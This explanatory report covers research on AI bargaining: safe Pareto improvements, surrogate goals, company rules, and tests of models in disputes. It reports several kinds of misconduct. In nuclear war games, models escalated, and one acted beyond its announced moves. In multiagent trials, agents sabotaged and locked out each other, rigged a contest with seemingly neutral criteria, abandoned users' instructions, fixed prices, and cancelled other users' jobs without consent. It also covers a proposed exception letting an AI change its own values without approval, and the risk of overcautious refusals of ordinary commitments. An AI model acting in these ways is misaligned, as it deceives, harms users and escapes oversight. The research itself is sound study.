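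In the partial solution, each program announces a set of fallbacks it would accept, and this set can depend on the other program. If the two sets overlap, an agreed rule picks a fallback that is in both. The parties only need to coordinate on a rule, as they would on a programming language, because they can adjust their sets to get the same result under any rule.

A party can safely include any fallback that leaves it no worse off than it would otherwise be, as long as the other side gets no more than that side could have had by giving in completely, so that the offer doesn't reward stubbornness. In the meeting example, giving in completely is worth 1 to either user, so both assistants can include the third slot.

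More exactly, an outcome is efficient if no other outcome would benefit one party without harming another. The theorem guarantees each party at least

min *u*<sub>i</sub>(*a*), taken over all efficient outcomes *a*

which is the party's payoff in whichever efficient outcome it likes least. In the meeting example, this floor is 1 for each user.

The guaranteed minimum can be low. If two sides can divide 100 units in any way, including giving everything to one of them, each side's worst efficient outcome is 0. Guaranteeing 0 doesn't help in Fearon's example, where each side already expects 30 from war. The guarantee matters when conflict would be worse than complete surrender, as with the doomsday device or a threat to cause extreme suffering. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* targets catastrophic failures, including wars between great powers and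 "flash wars" between AIs.

Renegotiating many times doesn't raise the guaranteed minimum by much. DiGiovanni and his colleagues proved that two parties can improve on the previous outcome in every round and still end up barely above that minimum. This can happen if each expects the other to concede almost everything by the end, and so offers only a little in each round.

The theorem also requires the parties to know each other's payoffs, submit their programs simultaneously, and verify how an opponent's program would have responded to programs they didn't submit. If they couldn't verify this, a party couldn't tell whether its offer of a fallback had made the opponent more aggressive. In unpublished work, CLR has found that the core argument doesn't seem to need simultaneous commitments, but DiGiovanni says this needs a more careful check.

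DiGiovanni also acknowledges that the published algorithm offers the fallback to any opponent using the same general type of program, so the opponent has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. Making the offer conditional would probably fix this, but he has not yet confirmed it formally. The result is more useful as evidence that rivals could have a reason to limit their losses than as a design for developers to use today.

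### Promises that others can check afterwards

Some SPIs need much less transparency. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studied promises that an observer can check by watching what the parties do. A court could enforce such promises, or breaking them could damage a party's reputation. People could use them too, because nobody has to inspect anyone's reasoning.

In the main example, melting ice opens a sea route between two countries. Each country can claim the disputed part by announcement or by sending its navy. The countries agree to settle the matter with a token game, in which each secretly writes "announcement" or "navy" on a piece of paper and they reveal their choices together before any ships move. They then carry out the plan they had agreed on for that combination of choices, which makes an outcome originally worth *v* to a country worth 0.6*v* + 2.

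| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both write "announcement" | 2 and 2 | 3.2 and 3.2 |
| One writes "navy" | 5 for the navy, 0 for the other | 5 and 2 |
| Both write "navy" | −10 and −10 | −4 and −4 |

Sauerberg and Oesterheld give −5.5 for the last outcome, but their formula requires −4. The countries could achieve this by tossing a coin to decide between joint control and war.

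The extra value comes from outcomes that the countries would never reach by themselves. If both claimed the whole route, including each other's waters, and only one sent its navy, the one that sent it would get 8 and the other −1. A lottery that gives the country that wrote "navy" a two-thirds chance of getting the 8, with the loser getting −1, is therefore worth 5 on average to that country and 2 to the other.

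Because the same formula applies to every outcome, each country has the same reasons to write "navy" as it previously had for sending one. In the game of chicken, by contrast, padding the cars changed only the outcome of a crash, so it made the drivers more reckless.

However, using one formula for every outcome rules out many improvements. In the game of chicken, a win for either driver is already efficient, so an SPI can't change the payoffs of 5 and 1. The only formula *mv* + *b* that leaves both numbers unchanged is *v* itself, which also leaves the crash payoffs unchanged. A plain token game therefore can't help the drivers.

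In their 2026 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld solve this by involving an outside bettor:

1. The drivers promise to swerve in reality, whatever they write in the token game, and to settle the difference in money.
2. If both write "dare", each pays 12 to whoever holds a certain security. This takes each driver from 3 to −9, as in a real crash.
3. The drivers sell the security to the bettor beforehand and share the proceeds.

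If the bettor expects each driver to write "dare" with probability 1/6, the security is worth 24 × 1/36 = 2/3. Each driver gains 1/3 however the game turns out, and nobody crashes. The drivers must not make other commitments before the sale, because they could otherwise raise the price by promising to be reckless. The bettor must have no influence over how they play, and the price should stay hidden until afterwards.

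The scheme works in almost any game whose total payoff isn't fixed. But it assumes the parties can pay any sum and that money can stand in for any loss. Few parties could pay a sum that would hurt them as much as a catastrophic war, so the scheme suits commercial disputes better than the conflicts that most worry CLR.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested several types of SPI on 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine actions per player. Token games with payments between players allowed SPIs much more often than earlier methods did, and the gains were larger. But payments tended to make it harder to agree on which SPI to use, because they add ways to divide the gains. Since the payoffs were random, these tests don't show how often an SPI would exist in real disputes.

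Finding an SPI can also take a lot of computation. The earlier paper, *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, determined how hard it is to tell whether a game has one:

| Type of promise | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Parties give up certain actions | NP-complete |
| Token game whose outcomes can be lotteries | Polynomial time |
| Token game without lotteries | Polynomial time for any fixed number of players, quasi-polynomial time in general |
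| One party reveals what it would have done and commits to a substitute | NP-hard |
| All parties reveal what they would have done and commit jointly to substitutes | Polynomial time |

"Polynomial time" means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the game, and quasi-polynomial time is somewhat slower. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem, including the NP-complete ones. Even checking whether a *given* promise to give up actions is an SPI is as hard as the graph isomorphism problem, which is to decide whether two networks have the same structure.

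A promise to give up an action is perhaps the simplest kind to make and check, but it is among the hardest to design well. However, these results concern the worst cases, and when a dispute has only a few options, searching through them may be easy.

Joint substitution is both more powerful and easier to compute. It produces an SPI whenever at least one outcome the parties might reach is inefficient. But it is hard for a party to prove what it would have done otherwise. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that a party could plan to copy a public figure or follow the advice of a forthcoming paper, so that others can later see what its default was. An AI that decides by its own reasoning would need another way to prove its default.

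### Would advanced AIs do this without help?

DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to adopt SPIs unaided, but he is unsure enough to think that improving the odds could still be worthwhile. AIs that are good at ordinary tasks may not reason carefully about new ways of bargaining. Even AIs that understand SPIs might not adopt them before a conflict breaks out.

The early mistakes he worries about could cause SPI lock-out, in which an AI loses the means or the incentive to use SPIs later. It could lose the means if its predecessor bound it to a demand that leaves no room for a fallback. It could lose the incentive if it set its demands before adopting a surrogate goal, since rivals might suspect that it had inflated those demands. If surrogate goals work only when they come before all other bargaining commitments, a developer could lose the option just by putting off the decision.

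Nobody knows how often such mistakes would happen, and DiGiovanni doesn't estimate it. His argument also gives developers a reason to be cautious about SPIs. Researchers don't yet know exactly when rivals would accept one, so a developer who rushed to build in a particular version might damage the incentives that version relies on. For now, CLR plans to ask AI companies to keep the option open where this takes little effort, and not to make difficult or far-reaching changes to how they train their models.

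## What have AI companies been asked to do about commitments, threats and bargaining for users?

CLR now plans to make a modest request of AI companies, cut down from a longer list. Since 2022, its researchers have suggested guidance for the people who supervise AIs, more caution from AIs, better training material, a checklist for developers and an exception to a common safety rule. No company could yet adopt any of these as a policy without further work.

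### Guidance for overseers

The manual that Clifton and his colleagues proposed for overseers would matter most when an AI asks for permission to make a binding commitment. Overseers can often use common sense to judge other requests, such as requests to spend money or delete files, but it is a worse guide to commitments because the choice that looks most peaceful may be a mistake.

Suppose Bob proposes how to split 100 units and Alice can only accept or reject. If she rejects, both get nothing. To avoid that outcome, Alice's AI asks to bind itself to accept any offer above 20. Alice approves because this seems cautious. Bob then offers 21 and keeps 79.

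If they had waited, they might have found a policy that Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed for this game. An agent that considers 50 fair accepts a lower offer with a probability just low enough that Bob gains nothing by making it. If Bob offers 21 and keeps 79, the agent accepts slightly less than 50/79 of the time, or about 63%. Bob then expects a little under 50, so he would do better to offer an even split. The hasty commitment could therefore leave Alice with 29 fewer units. But Yudkowsky's policy helps only if Bob learns of it before he fixes his demand.

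In 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) summarised earlier internal work on an "overseer's manual" for avoiding high-stakes mistakes in acausal trade, according to its annual review. In acausal trade, agents that can't communicate cooperate by reasoning about what the other would do. CLR wrote the summaries for other researchers in that field, not for AI companies. Someone deciding whether a company's agent may make a binding demand of a rival would need simpler guidance on whether the AI can wait until it has seen the rival's commitment, and what will happen if the two demands clash.

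### Caution before unconditional commitments

The AI itself also needs to be careful, because a manual doesn't help when an AI acts without asking anyone. DiGiovanni counts a model as failing if it endorses a commitment that might rule out safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), even if the user specifically asked for it.

For example, a user might tell an agent to demand 60% of a resource and to write the demand into instructions that nobody can revoke. A more careful model would point out that this leaves no fallback, and could suggest adding one while keeping the demand at 60%, as a renegotiation program does.

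This proposal could affect everyday business, since final offers, fixed prices and signed contracts are all commitments. A company whose model refused to make them would probably lose customers to a company whose model agreed to. A warning before an unusual and irreversible commitment would disrupt business much less than a refusal, but users could ignore it.

Too much caution about commitments could also be counterproductive. A renegotiation program is a commitment, and so is a surrogate goal, because DiGiovanni counts changes to an AI's values as commitments. A model that had learned to avoid binding itself might put off adopting either, and might miss the early deals that Forethought defends. Forethought imagines society preparing for such deals before AI progress speeds up sharply, with AI tools for arbitration and institutions that promise to honour what the parties agree.

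DiGiovanni acknowledges that trying to prevent SPI lock-out could have large, harmful side effects. This is one reason he focuses on narrow, obvious mistakes rather than trying to change how models bargain in general.

### Training material and a checklist

Perhaps the easiest proposal to adopt is for companies to include good material about SPIs in their training data. A model trained on it might recognise an opportunity for an SPI that neither the user nor the developer had thought of. The company wouldn't have to write a new rule or decide in advance which SPI was best.

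Reading about SPIs may not be enough, though, because DiGiovanni found that current models reason poorly about them. A model that learned only half the idea might also do harm. It could learn that fallbacks make failed negotiations less damaging and raise its demands, without learning why this would deter rivals. Good material would therefore have to cover how SPIs fail as well as examples where they work.

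The checklist would be for developers and other people involved in decisions, as well as for AIs. DiGiovanni plans to collect scenarios in which an early decision makes SPIs impossible or unattractive, and then reduce them to a few simple risk factors. Going by the risks he has already described, a developer might check three things before letting an AI make binding agreements:

- Could the AI bind a successor to a demand that leaves no room for a fallback?
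- Will it set its demands before anyone has decided whether it should have a surrogate goal?
- Does any rule against changing its values still make sense if no human can be reached?

A "yes" to either of the first two questions would show the developer where to look before the choice became permanent, though it wouldn't prove the design was wrong.

DiGiovanni may abandon the checklist. If most of the danger comes from races to commit, a developer who follows every item could still face a rival who has already made a demand. The checklist may be unnecessary if most of the danger comes from people and AIs not knowing about SPIs, because telling them might be enough. In either case, the collection of scenarios could help CLR design tests and explain the problem to companies.

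### When a safety rule blocks a surrogate goal

The agenda's most detailed example of lock-out is a rule that an AI may not change its values without human approval. If a war killed everyone able to give that approval, the rule could keep the AI from adopting a surrogate goal, even though its developers meant only to require permission. This matters if a rival AI also survived, because the rival could still threaten things the AI values.

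DiGiovanni suggests an exception that would let the AI change its values without approval only if the change was to adopt a surrogate goal and it was impossible to check with humans. He thinks this would preserve the option with minimal risk of misalignment.

In the case he describes, that seems right, since the rule can no longer protect anyone's control over the AI. But an AI might use the exception while people are still alive. Developers may be unable to tell a harmless change to an AI's goals from a dangerous one, or to reverse the change afterwards, so they have good reason to forbid AIs from rewriting their own goals. Under the exception, the AI would have to judge whether both conditions were met when it believed nobody could correct it. An AI in an isolated test might wrongly conclude that humanity was gone, and a misaligned AI would have a motive to reach that conclusion.

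A surrogate goal is also a bigger change than the vase example suggests. DiGiovanni describes an agent that designs its successor to care slightly *more* about the surrogate goal than about the agent's own goal, so that threats target the surrogate goal instead. If the AI chose the surrogate goal badly, it might sacrifice what its developers cared about to protect that goal.

The exception might also come too late. An AI may have to adopt surrogate goals before it makes any other bargaining commitments, and an AI that has just survived a war has probably made some already.

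Developers could deal with some of these problems by approving a particular surrogate goal in advance. The AI wouldn't have to invent one when nobody could check it, and if it adopted the goal from the start, the order of its commitments would matter less. Alternatively, developers could leave the AI's values alone and only let it respond to threats *as if* it cared about the surrogate goal, which would give it less freedom to alter itself.

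The original rule also has some value in bargaining, because it stops an AI from making itself more stubborn or vindictive to gain an advantage over a rival. Any exception would have to be narrow enough to keep that protection.

### How the request shrank

By early 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had decided that it needed to work with AI companies. In its *2025 Plans*, it reasoned that many promising technical measures against s-risks would have to be implemented through those companies, government AI safety institutes and the wider AI safety community. It wanted to build relationships and a reputation in one area of research by the end of the year.

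CLR considered studying how AIs behave in long interactions with each other, including negotiations, but chose to study model personas instead. So its best-known recent work with language models is on emergent misalignment and inoculation prompting. That work may make AI companies more willing to listen to CLR, but it gives CLR little evidence about bargaining to show them.

By the end of 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk had begun to draft policies on safe Pareto improvements for AI companies. It said that in 2026 it would turn them into "fully fleshed-out, concrete, practical asks", with advice from other researchers and from contacts at the companies. It also considered combining them with related measures, such as getting AIs to think about "open-minded" decision theory. Roughly, an open-minded AI can revise its plans when it discovers a possibility it had never considered, so it would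 be less likely to stay bound by a commitment it made in ignorance.

In February 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) held a workshop on the draft proposals. According to CLR, people from outside the organisation stressed that the researchers needed to clear up more of the conceptual confusion and test models for unambiguously bad behaviour. CLR included both in the agenda it published in April.

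In that agenda, DiGiovanni plans a "pitch" to companies instead of a set of detailed policies. It is meant for technical staff who make decisions about training, deployment and commitments but may not know the relevant game theory. The pitch would explain SPIs and their historical precedents, give examples of leading models reasoning badly, and describe current practices that could cause lock-out, along with low-effort ways to avoid it. For now, the aim is to get companies to work together to keep the option open where feasible.

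There were good reasons to ask for less. It isn't yet clear from the theory when a company should act. If SPIs are harder to agree on when one side moves first, a company could lose the option by waiting. If surrogate goals have to come before every other commitment, the order of commitments matters more than the date. If neither is true, the company may be able to leave the matter to later AIs. A detailed policy would have to assume that one of these answers is right. CLR had also spent part of 2025 studying how attempts to promote SPIs could undermine them.

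The call for evidence also makes sense for companies. A theorem about programs that read each other's code may not persuade engineers to change a training process. A current model that makes an obviously reckless commitment would interest them more, because they could reproduce the mistake and check whether a change fixed it. DiGiovanni expects such examples to help when CLR approaches safety teams, although he is unsure how much we can learn about future models from current ones.

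DiGiovanni puts less emphasis on the danger that AIs will adopt SPIs too late, because asking people to avoid lock-out is less controversial than asking them to make SPIs a priority. The request to avoid lock-out therefore partly reflects what companies might accept, and not only what would reduce conflict most.

CLR said in its mid-2026 update that very limited staff capacity was also holding back its progress on SPIs. It reported an initial test of models, explanatory writing and work on a benchmark, but no finished pitch. It planned a four-week online course for August to find more researchers and help it choose whom to hire. CLR has since published plans for 2027 and says on its research page that they may change as experts comment.

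Asking for less was sensible given how much remained unknown, but "keep the option open" is too vague for an engineer to follow. A company would need to know which parts of its training or deployment threaten the option, and the agenda's only worked example of a rule to change is the one about values. Until CLR has more examples that are easy to implement and clearly safe, a sympathetic company would have little to put into practice.

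### What developers' own rules cover

AI companies have written rules that affect bargaining, mostly for reasons other than bargaining. In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic says its Claude models should be honest and considerate towards people they negotiate against, but don't have to represent those people's interests. Anthropic also wants Claude to basically never lie to anyone it deals with.

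When negotiating for a client, Claude can't invent a competing offer, misstate the client's lowest price, or threaten something it knows the client won't do. It could still deliver a sincere threat, such as a warning that the client will sue. Others have more reason to believe such a warning if they know that Claude doesn't bluff.

Anthropic asks Claude to be especially careful before taking potentially destructive actions when it is working with little supervision, because stopping at that point to get a person's confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile. An irrevocable demand backed by a threat might count as such an action, but Anthropic doesn't discuss that case.

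Under the constitution's own version of the rule about values, Claude should not influence the training or values of any AI, including itself, in ways that the people it answers to have forbidden or would forbid if asked. In DiGiovanni's example, nobody is left to ask, but Claude could still consider what those people would have said, so the rule might not become a complete ban. But Anthropic also tells Claude to become passive if it has strong evidence that its normal chain of oversight has been compromised, for instance because someone has stolen the model. If Claude treated human extinction the same way, it would neither adopt a surrogate goal nor go on fighting.

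OpenAI is stricter about new goals. The December 2025 version of its *Model Spec* allows its models to pursue only goals that follow from their instructions, and rules out extra ones such as preserving themselves or acquiring resources. A surrogate goal is an extra goal, so a model could adopt one only if its instructions covered it. OpenAI also wants agents to work within an agreed scope, which includes the side effects they may cause and when they must stop for approval. A business could use that scope to keep its agent from making binding demands. OpenAI's basic rule against misleading people is about the user, so it protects the other side in a negotiation less than Anthropic's rule does.

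Microsoft released a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own models in September 2026. The magazine *THE Journal* reported that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown and must fail a task if they can only complete it by working around the rules. A model that followed these requirements strictly would obey a ban on changing its values even when the ban no longer served its purpose. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to revise it to guide development from 2027, so it could still add exceptions.

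### Rules for businesses that use negotiating agents

A business that uses an AI negotiator also needs to know which of the negotiator's promises will bind it. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law addressed this in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), which countries can adopt as law. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the model law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. A company therefore couldn't escape a contract merely because no employee had read it.

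The model law also has an optional provision for unexpected actions by an agent. If a company's agent agrees to sell a warehouse for one dollar, for example, the buyer can't rely on that promise if they knew or should have known that the company could not reasonably have expected it. A hard bargain that the company had asked for would still be binding. Courts could therefore make some of an agent's commitments believable even if nobody can inspect its code.

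The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026, advises organisations to limit what their agents can do and to require human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. This resembles CLR's advice about commitments, but an employee who has to approve a demand would still need to know what makes a demand dangerous.

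### Similar rules, separate origins

Some of these rules would do part of what the researchers want:

| Proposal | Closest published rule | What the rule leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance for overseers | Singapore's advice on human approval before irreversible actions | How to judge a bargaining commitment |
| Caution before unconditional commitments | Anthropic's caution before destructive actions and OpenAI's agreed scope | Incompatible demands and instructions to successors |
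| Exception for surrogate goals | Anthropic's test of what people would forbid if asked | Any permission to adopt a surrogate goal |
| Training material on SPIs | None of the rules above | The whole proposal |
| Checklist for lock-out | None of the rules above | The whole proposal |

The resemblance is not evidence that CLR influenced the rules. Worries about irreversible mistakes, deception and loss of human control are common in AI safety, and any of them could have led a company to the same wording. The dates also make a direct link with CLR's recent proposals less likely, because OpenAI and Anthropic published these versions before the February workshop, when CLR was still drafting its policies. Microsoft's draft came later, but its relevant parts concern human control in general and don't address surrogate goals.

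The companies could have picked up earlier ideas from published work or private conversations, and CLR has contacts among their staff. Showing that a rule came from one of the proposals would require a citation, an account from the people who wrote the rule, or a draft that changed after they read the proposal. A rule that mentioned surrogate goals or fallbacks for incompatible demands would also be suggestive, because few people outside this field would have thought to include either.

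## What do tests show about models' readiness to escalate, threaten and lock in demands?

In 2026, several research groups tested how models behave in disputes and got very different results. In one test, models used nuclear weapons in almost every game. In another, agents that had been sabotaging each other apologised, cleaned up and asked for a human to step in.

### What a test has to separate

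A conflict-proneness evaluation is meant to measure how inclined a model is to escalate, threaten, act spitefully or make reckless commitments, but it can easily measure ability instead. For example, *PieArena* (2026) reports that leading models negotiate at the level of business-school students. A high score on that test doesn't show whether a model would make threats if the talks went badly. A model may also make no threats because it didn't notice that it could.

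A model's threats may also reflect the role it was given. If a prompt makes it the blustering leader of a nuclear power, its threats may only show how it predicts such a leader would talk. Testers can check this by changing the role while keeping the available choices the same.

Telling recklessness from justified firmness is harder, because a test has to specify both the AI's payoff from war and the probability that a demand leads to it. Suppose an AI in Fearon's dispute can settle for 40 units or demand 60, and the demand leads to war with probability *q*. If war is worth 30 units to the AI, the demand is worth 60 − 30*q* on average, which is more than 40 whenever *q* is below two-thirds. If the AI would instead lose 100 units in a war, the demand is worth 60 − 160*q*, which is more than 40 only when *q* is below one-eighth.

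Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda*, a 2024 plan that CLR has since replaced, lists what such tests should look for. It includes tendencies to make large threats, to escalate, and to punish wrongdoers disproportionately. It also includes preferences, namely spite, vengefulness (spite towards those who seem to have wronged the model) and a willingness to gamble. Taylor also wanted to test whether models lack useful abilities, such as finding a deal that benefits everyone or designing a surrogate goal. CLR planned not to test for dangerous abilities because other organisations were already doing so.

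Taylor's standard for a preference is demanding. A model has one only if it acts to bring about the same result across a wide range of situations, including some unlike its training. Harsh punishment also has to be told apart from enforcing a reasonable norm. For the near future Taylor favoured tests of behaviour over attempts to read a model's internal workings, and proposed several ways to check the tests themselves:

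- Measure the same property in different ways and see whether the results agree.
- Where they disagree, find out which one better predicts what the model does in a new situation.
- Make small changes to the wording and see whether the result survives.
- Look for cases in which the test gives the wrong answer.

The agenda also covered ways of changing these properties. Maxime Riché was training models to be spiteful in simple games, to see whether the spite spread to other settings. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) took up another project on Taylor's list, which was to give language models surrogate goals and check for side effects.

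### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model did the following without seeing the other's current move:

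1. It assessed the situation and the opponent's credibility.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It announced what it intended to do, then privately chose what it would really do.

The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons, and in 76% at least one side threatened a strategic strike on the enemy's homeland. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level.

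| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini chose strategic nuclear war deliberately, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, to represent accidents.

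No model used any of the eight actions ranging from a minimal concession to surrender. The mildest action any model took was returning to its starting position. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

The rules explain some of this. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to how much further it went, and enough territory won the game. Every gain came at the other side's expense, so a player trying to win had little reason to concede. As with the constant-sum games used in training, the results can't be used to tell whether a model is trying to win or trying to make its rival lose. The game also leaves out most of the waste of real wars, because a ruined country could still win on territory.

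The briefings may also have pushed the models toward violence. One leader's profile described him as unpredictable, with a high tolerance for risk, and some scenarios warned that the opportunity might not come again. Payne replies that every model played both sides and that they behaved very differently under the same briefings. That is good evidence that the models differ from each other, but it doesn't show how much of the violence common to all of them came from the game.

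The more useful findings show how a single model's behavior changed with the scenario. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and never won. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75% of the time. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, which may have contributed. Claude's honesty depended on the stakes. When taking mild actions, it did what it had announced 84% of the time, so it would have seemed trustworthy in a test limited to minor disputes. At higher levels of escalation, it usually went further than it had said it would.

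### The same model in different tests

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, got much lower figures by asking for one decision at a time. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, the model acted as an adviser to a real nuclear-armed state and chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Eight models answered every version of every question five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

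The models chose a nuclear option in 8% to 23% of escalation answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview used nuclear weapons most often, 1.9% of the time.

Part of the difference from Payne's result comes from counting nuclear use per game instead of per decision. His games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision carried an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, 45% of games would include it. With a 10% chance, 96% would. Decisions in a crisis aren't independent, since one strike makes another more likely, but the calculation shows how nuclear use can occur in a large share of games even when models hold back in most of their decisions.

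The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, even though only the order of the options changed between runs. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, which could reflect either a stereotype or a reasonable view of its position. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike made three models choose nuclear options more often.

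The models also showed no general hawkishness, since 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models differed significantly on escalation but none did on whether a state should acquire nuclear weapons. By Taylor's standard, these results are poor evidence of a settled preference.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that even the language a model reasons in can affect its advice. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest with an opponent that couldn't retaliate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded as follows in 30 runs per case.

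| Adviser's position | Launches, prompt in English | Launches, prompt in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Losing badly | 97% | 90% |
| Level with the opponent | 93% | 17% |
| Winning easily | 40% | 0% |

A further test of the easy win kept the prompt in English but told the model which language to think in. The model launched in 93% of runs when told to think in English and 37% when told to think in Japanese. The English control result is perhaps more worrying than the effect of Japanese, because a seemingly neutral instruction raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%. Five of the other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

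Several models had refused to answer when Touchent asked them directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part once the prompt presented the decision as a move in an academic game. The prompt also told them that their leaders expected to win, and launching guaranteed a win. A high launch rate under those conditions may only show that the models were playing the game well. The result still matters because a user who wanted help with a real attack could also call it a game.

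GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies:

| Test | Behaviour | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Every game |
| Touchent | Launched against a defenceless opponent | 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Threatened or used nuclear force | Within the 8–23% range for all models |

Each figure in this table describes GPT-5.2 in one set-up, so nobody could tell from the table how aggressive the model is in general. A company that tested only one set-up could be either alarmed or reassured, depending on which one it tested.

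### Conflicts between agents at work

Agents can also come into conflict outside war games. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of a Claude model each had to convert the same program into a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to disable each other's work, disguise their own work and shut each other out of the system.

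Anthropic ran this test 120 times for each of several models, for four hours at a time. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Some of those truces came late, after one agent had locked the others out and then reversed the lockout. Anthropic concluded that more capable models aren't necessarily more cooperative and can take forceful action sooner.

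This experiment is the closest of these to AI conflict as defined at the start. The agents damaged each other's work without being prompted to be aggressive, in a situation modelled on one Anthropic had seen in actual use. But they had contradictory orders, so they persisted partly because they were following instructions.

The peaceful endings were not necessarily good outcomes. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the three languages. One agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour its own language, and it won. The losers kept to the agreement and abandoned their users' instructions. This avoided a longer fight, but a user who wanted the faithful delegate that Dafoe describes might object. In another of Anthropic's experiments, competing sellers with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. A test that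 counted every agreement between AIs as a success would count this price-fixing too.

Agents can also do badly together without any hostility. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single agent that serves all users with a team in which each user has their own agent. They used 77 scenarios in which users compete for something limited: a computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. When users competed for a computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a single Opus 5 agent.

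Much of the shortfall came from agents doing nothing or acting before they had read their messages. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders and bookings, one user made a special request, and the agent that placed the order often did so before reading the message about it. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 honoured the request 73.1% of the time, compared with 45.5% without the rule.

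In the clinic, a bad habit looked like a lack of ability. Teams of Opus 5 agents often failed to book urgent patients in time, usually because they chose a later day instead of moving a routine visit. New instructions, including one to insist on a same-day visit, raised their success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%.

In the computing-budget test, some agents did act against each other. GPT-5.6 and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Sonnet 5 agents averaged 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never did it. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, presumably because it freed the budget for more valuable work. An agent that cancels a stranger's trivial job to save an urgent one may therefore be helping the group. Sonnet 5 also judged whether the owners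 had consented, although it was one of the models being compared. The researchers didn't check its judgements against those of people, so the comparison of interference between companies is less certain than the scores.

None of these agents was trying to extort anything. Outside the well-known blackmail tests, in which a model threatens a person, there is little evidence about how models use threats to win concessions in everyday work.

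### Commitments that rule out a fallback

The experiments above also show little about locking in demands, because none let a model commit its successor to a demand. The Center on Long-Term Risk is designing tests for this. In its 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni lists six kinds of failure to look for, shown here with made-up examples.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Endorsing a commitment that could rule out a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) | The model drafts an irrevocable demand and doesn't mention a fallback |
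| Not suggesting an SPI when one is clearly advisable | The model sees a ruinous clash coming and only advises one side to give in |
| Misunderstanding SPIs | The model says that cutting both demands to 50% is an SPI, though a side that would have won 60% loses by it |
| Reasoning badly about them | The model rejects a fallback as a sign of weakness, despite proof that the rival will demand the same either way |
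| Overconfidence | The model treats foreknowledge independence as definitely necessary, which researchers still dispute |
| Not investigating before a major decision | The model has a week and a search tool, but commits without checking whether a fallback is possible |

DiGiovanni wants tests to count only unambiguous errors. Theorists haven't yet settled when a model is right to refuse an SPI, so a test that marked every refusal as a failure would penalise some sound decisions. It might also lead developers to train good judgement out of their models.

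This caution limits what the tests can catch. DiGiovanni thinks clear failures may turn up in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts. Some of the most dangerous choices may also be defensible. Two AIs that each demand 60% of what is at stake, after weighing the risks sensibly, might both pass the test and still end up at war. The tests measure whether a model understands its options, so a spiteful model could also pass.

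CLR plans to make the tests more realistic in stages. They begin with conversations in which the model only gives advice. Next, models would negotiate through agents they instruct, so a careless instruction would have consequences. Later tests would use richer settings, including the existing MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures that records harmful choices, and Welfare Diplomacy, a version of the board game Diplomacy with more room for cooperation. CLR also lists Payne's simulation, which would probably need new scoring first, because a fallback can help both sides only if both lose something by fighting.

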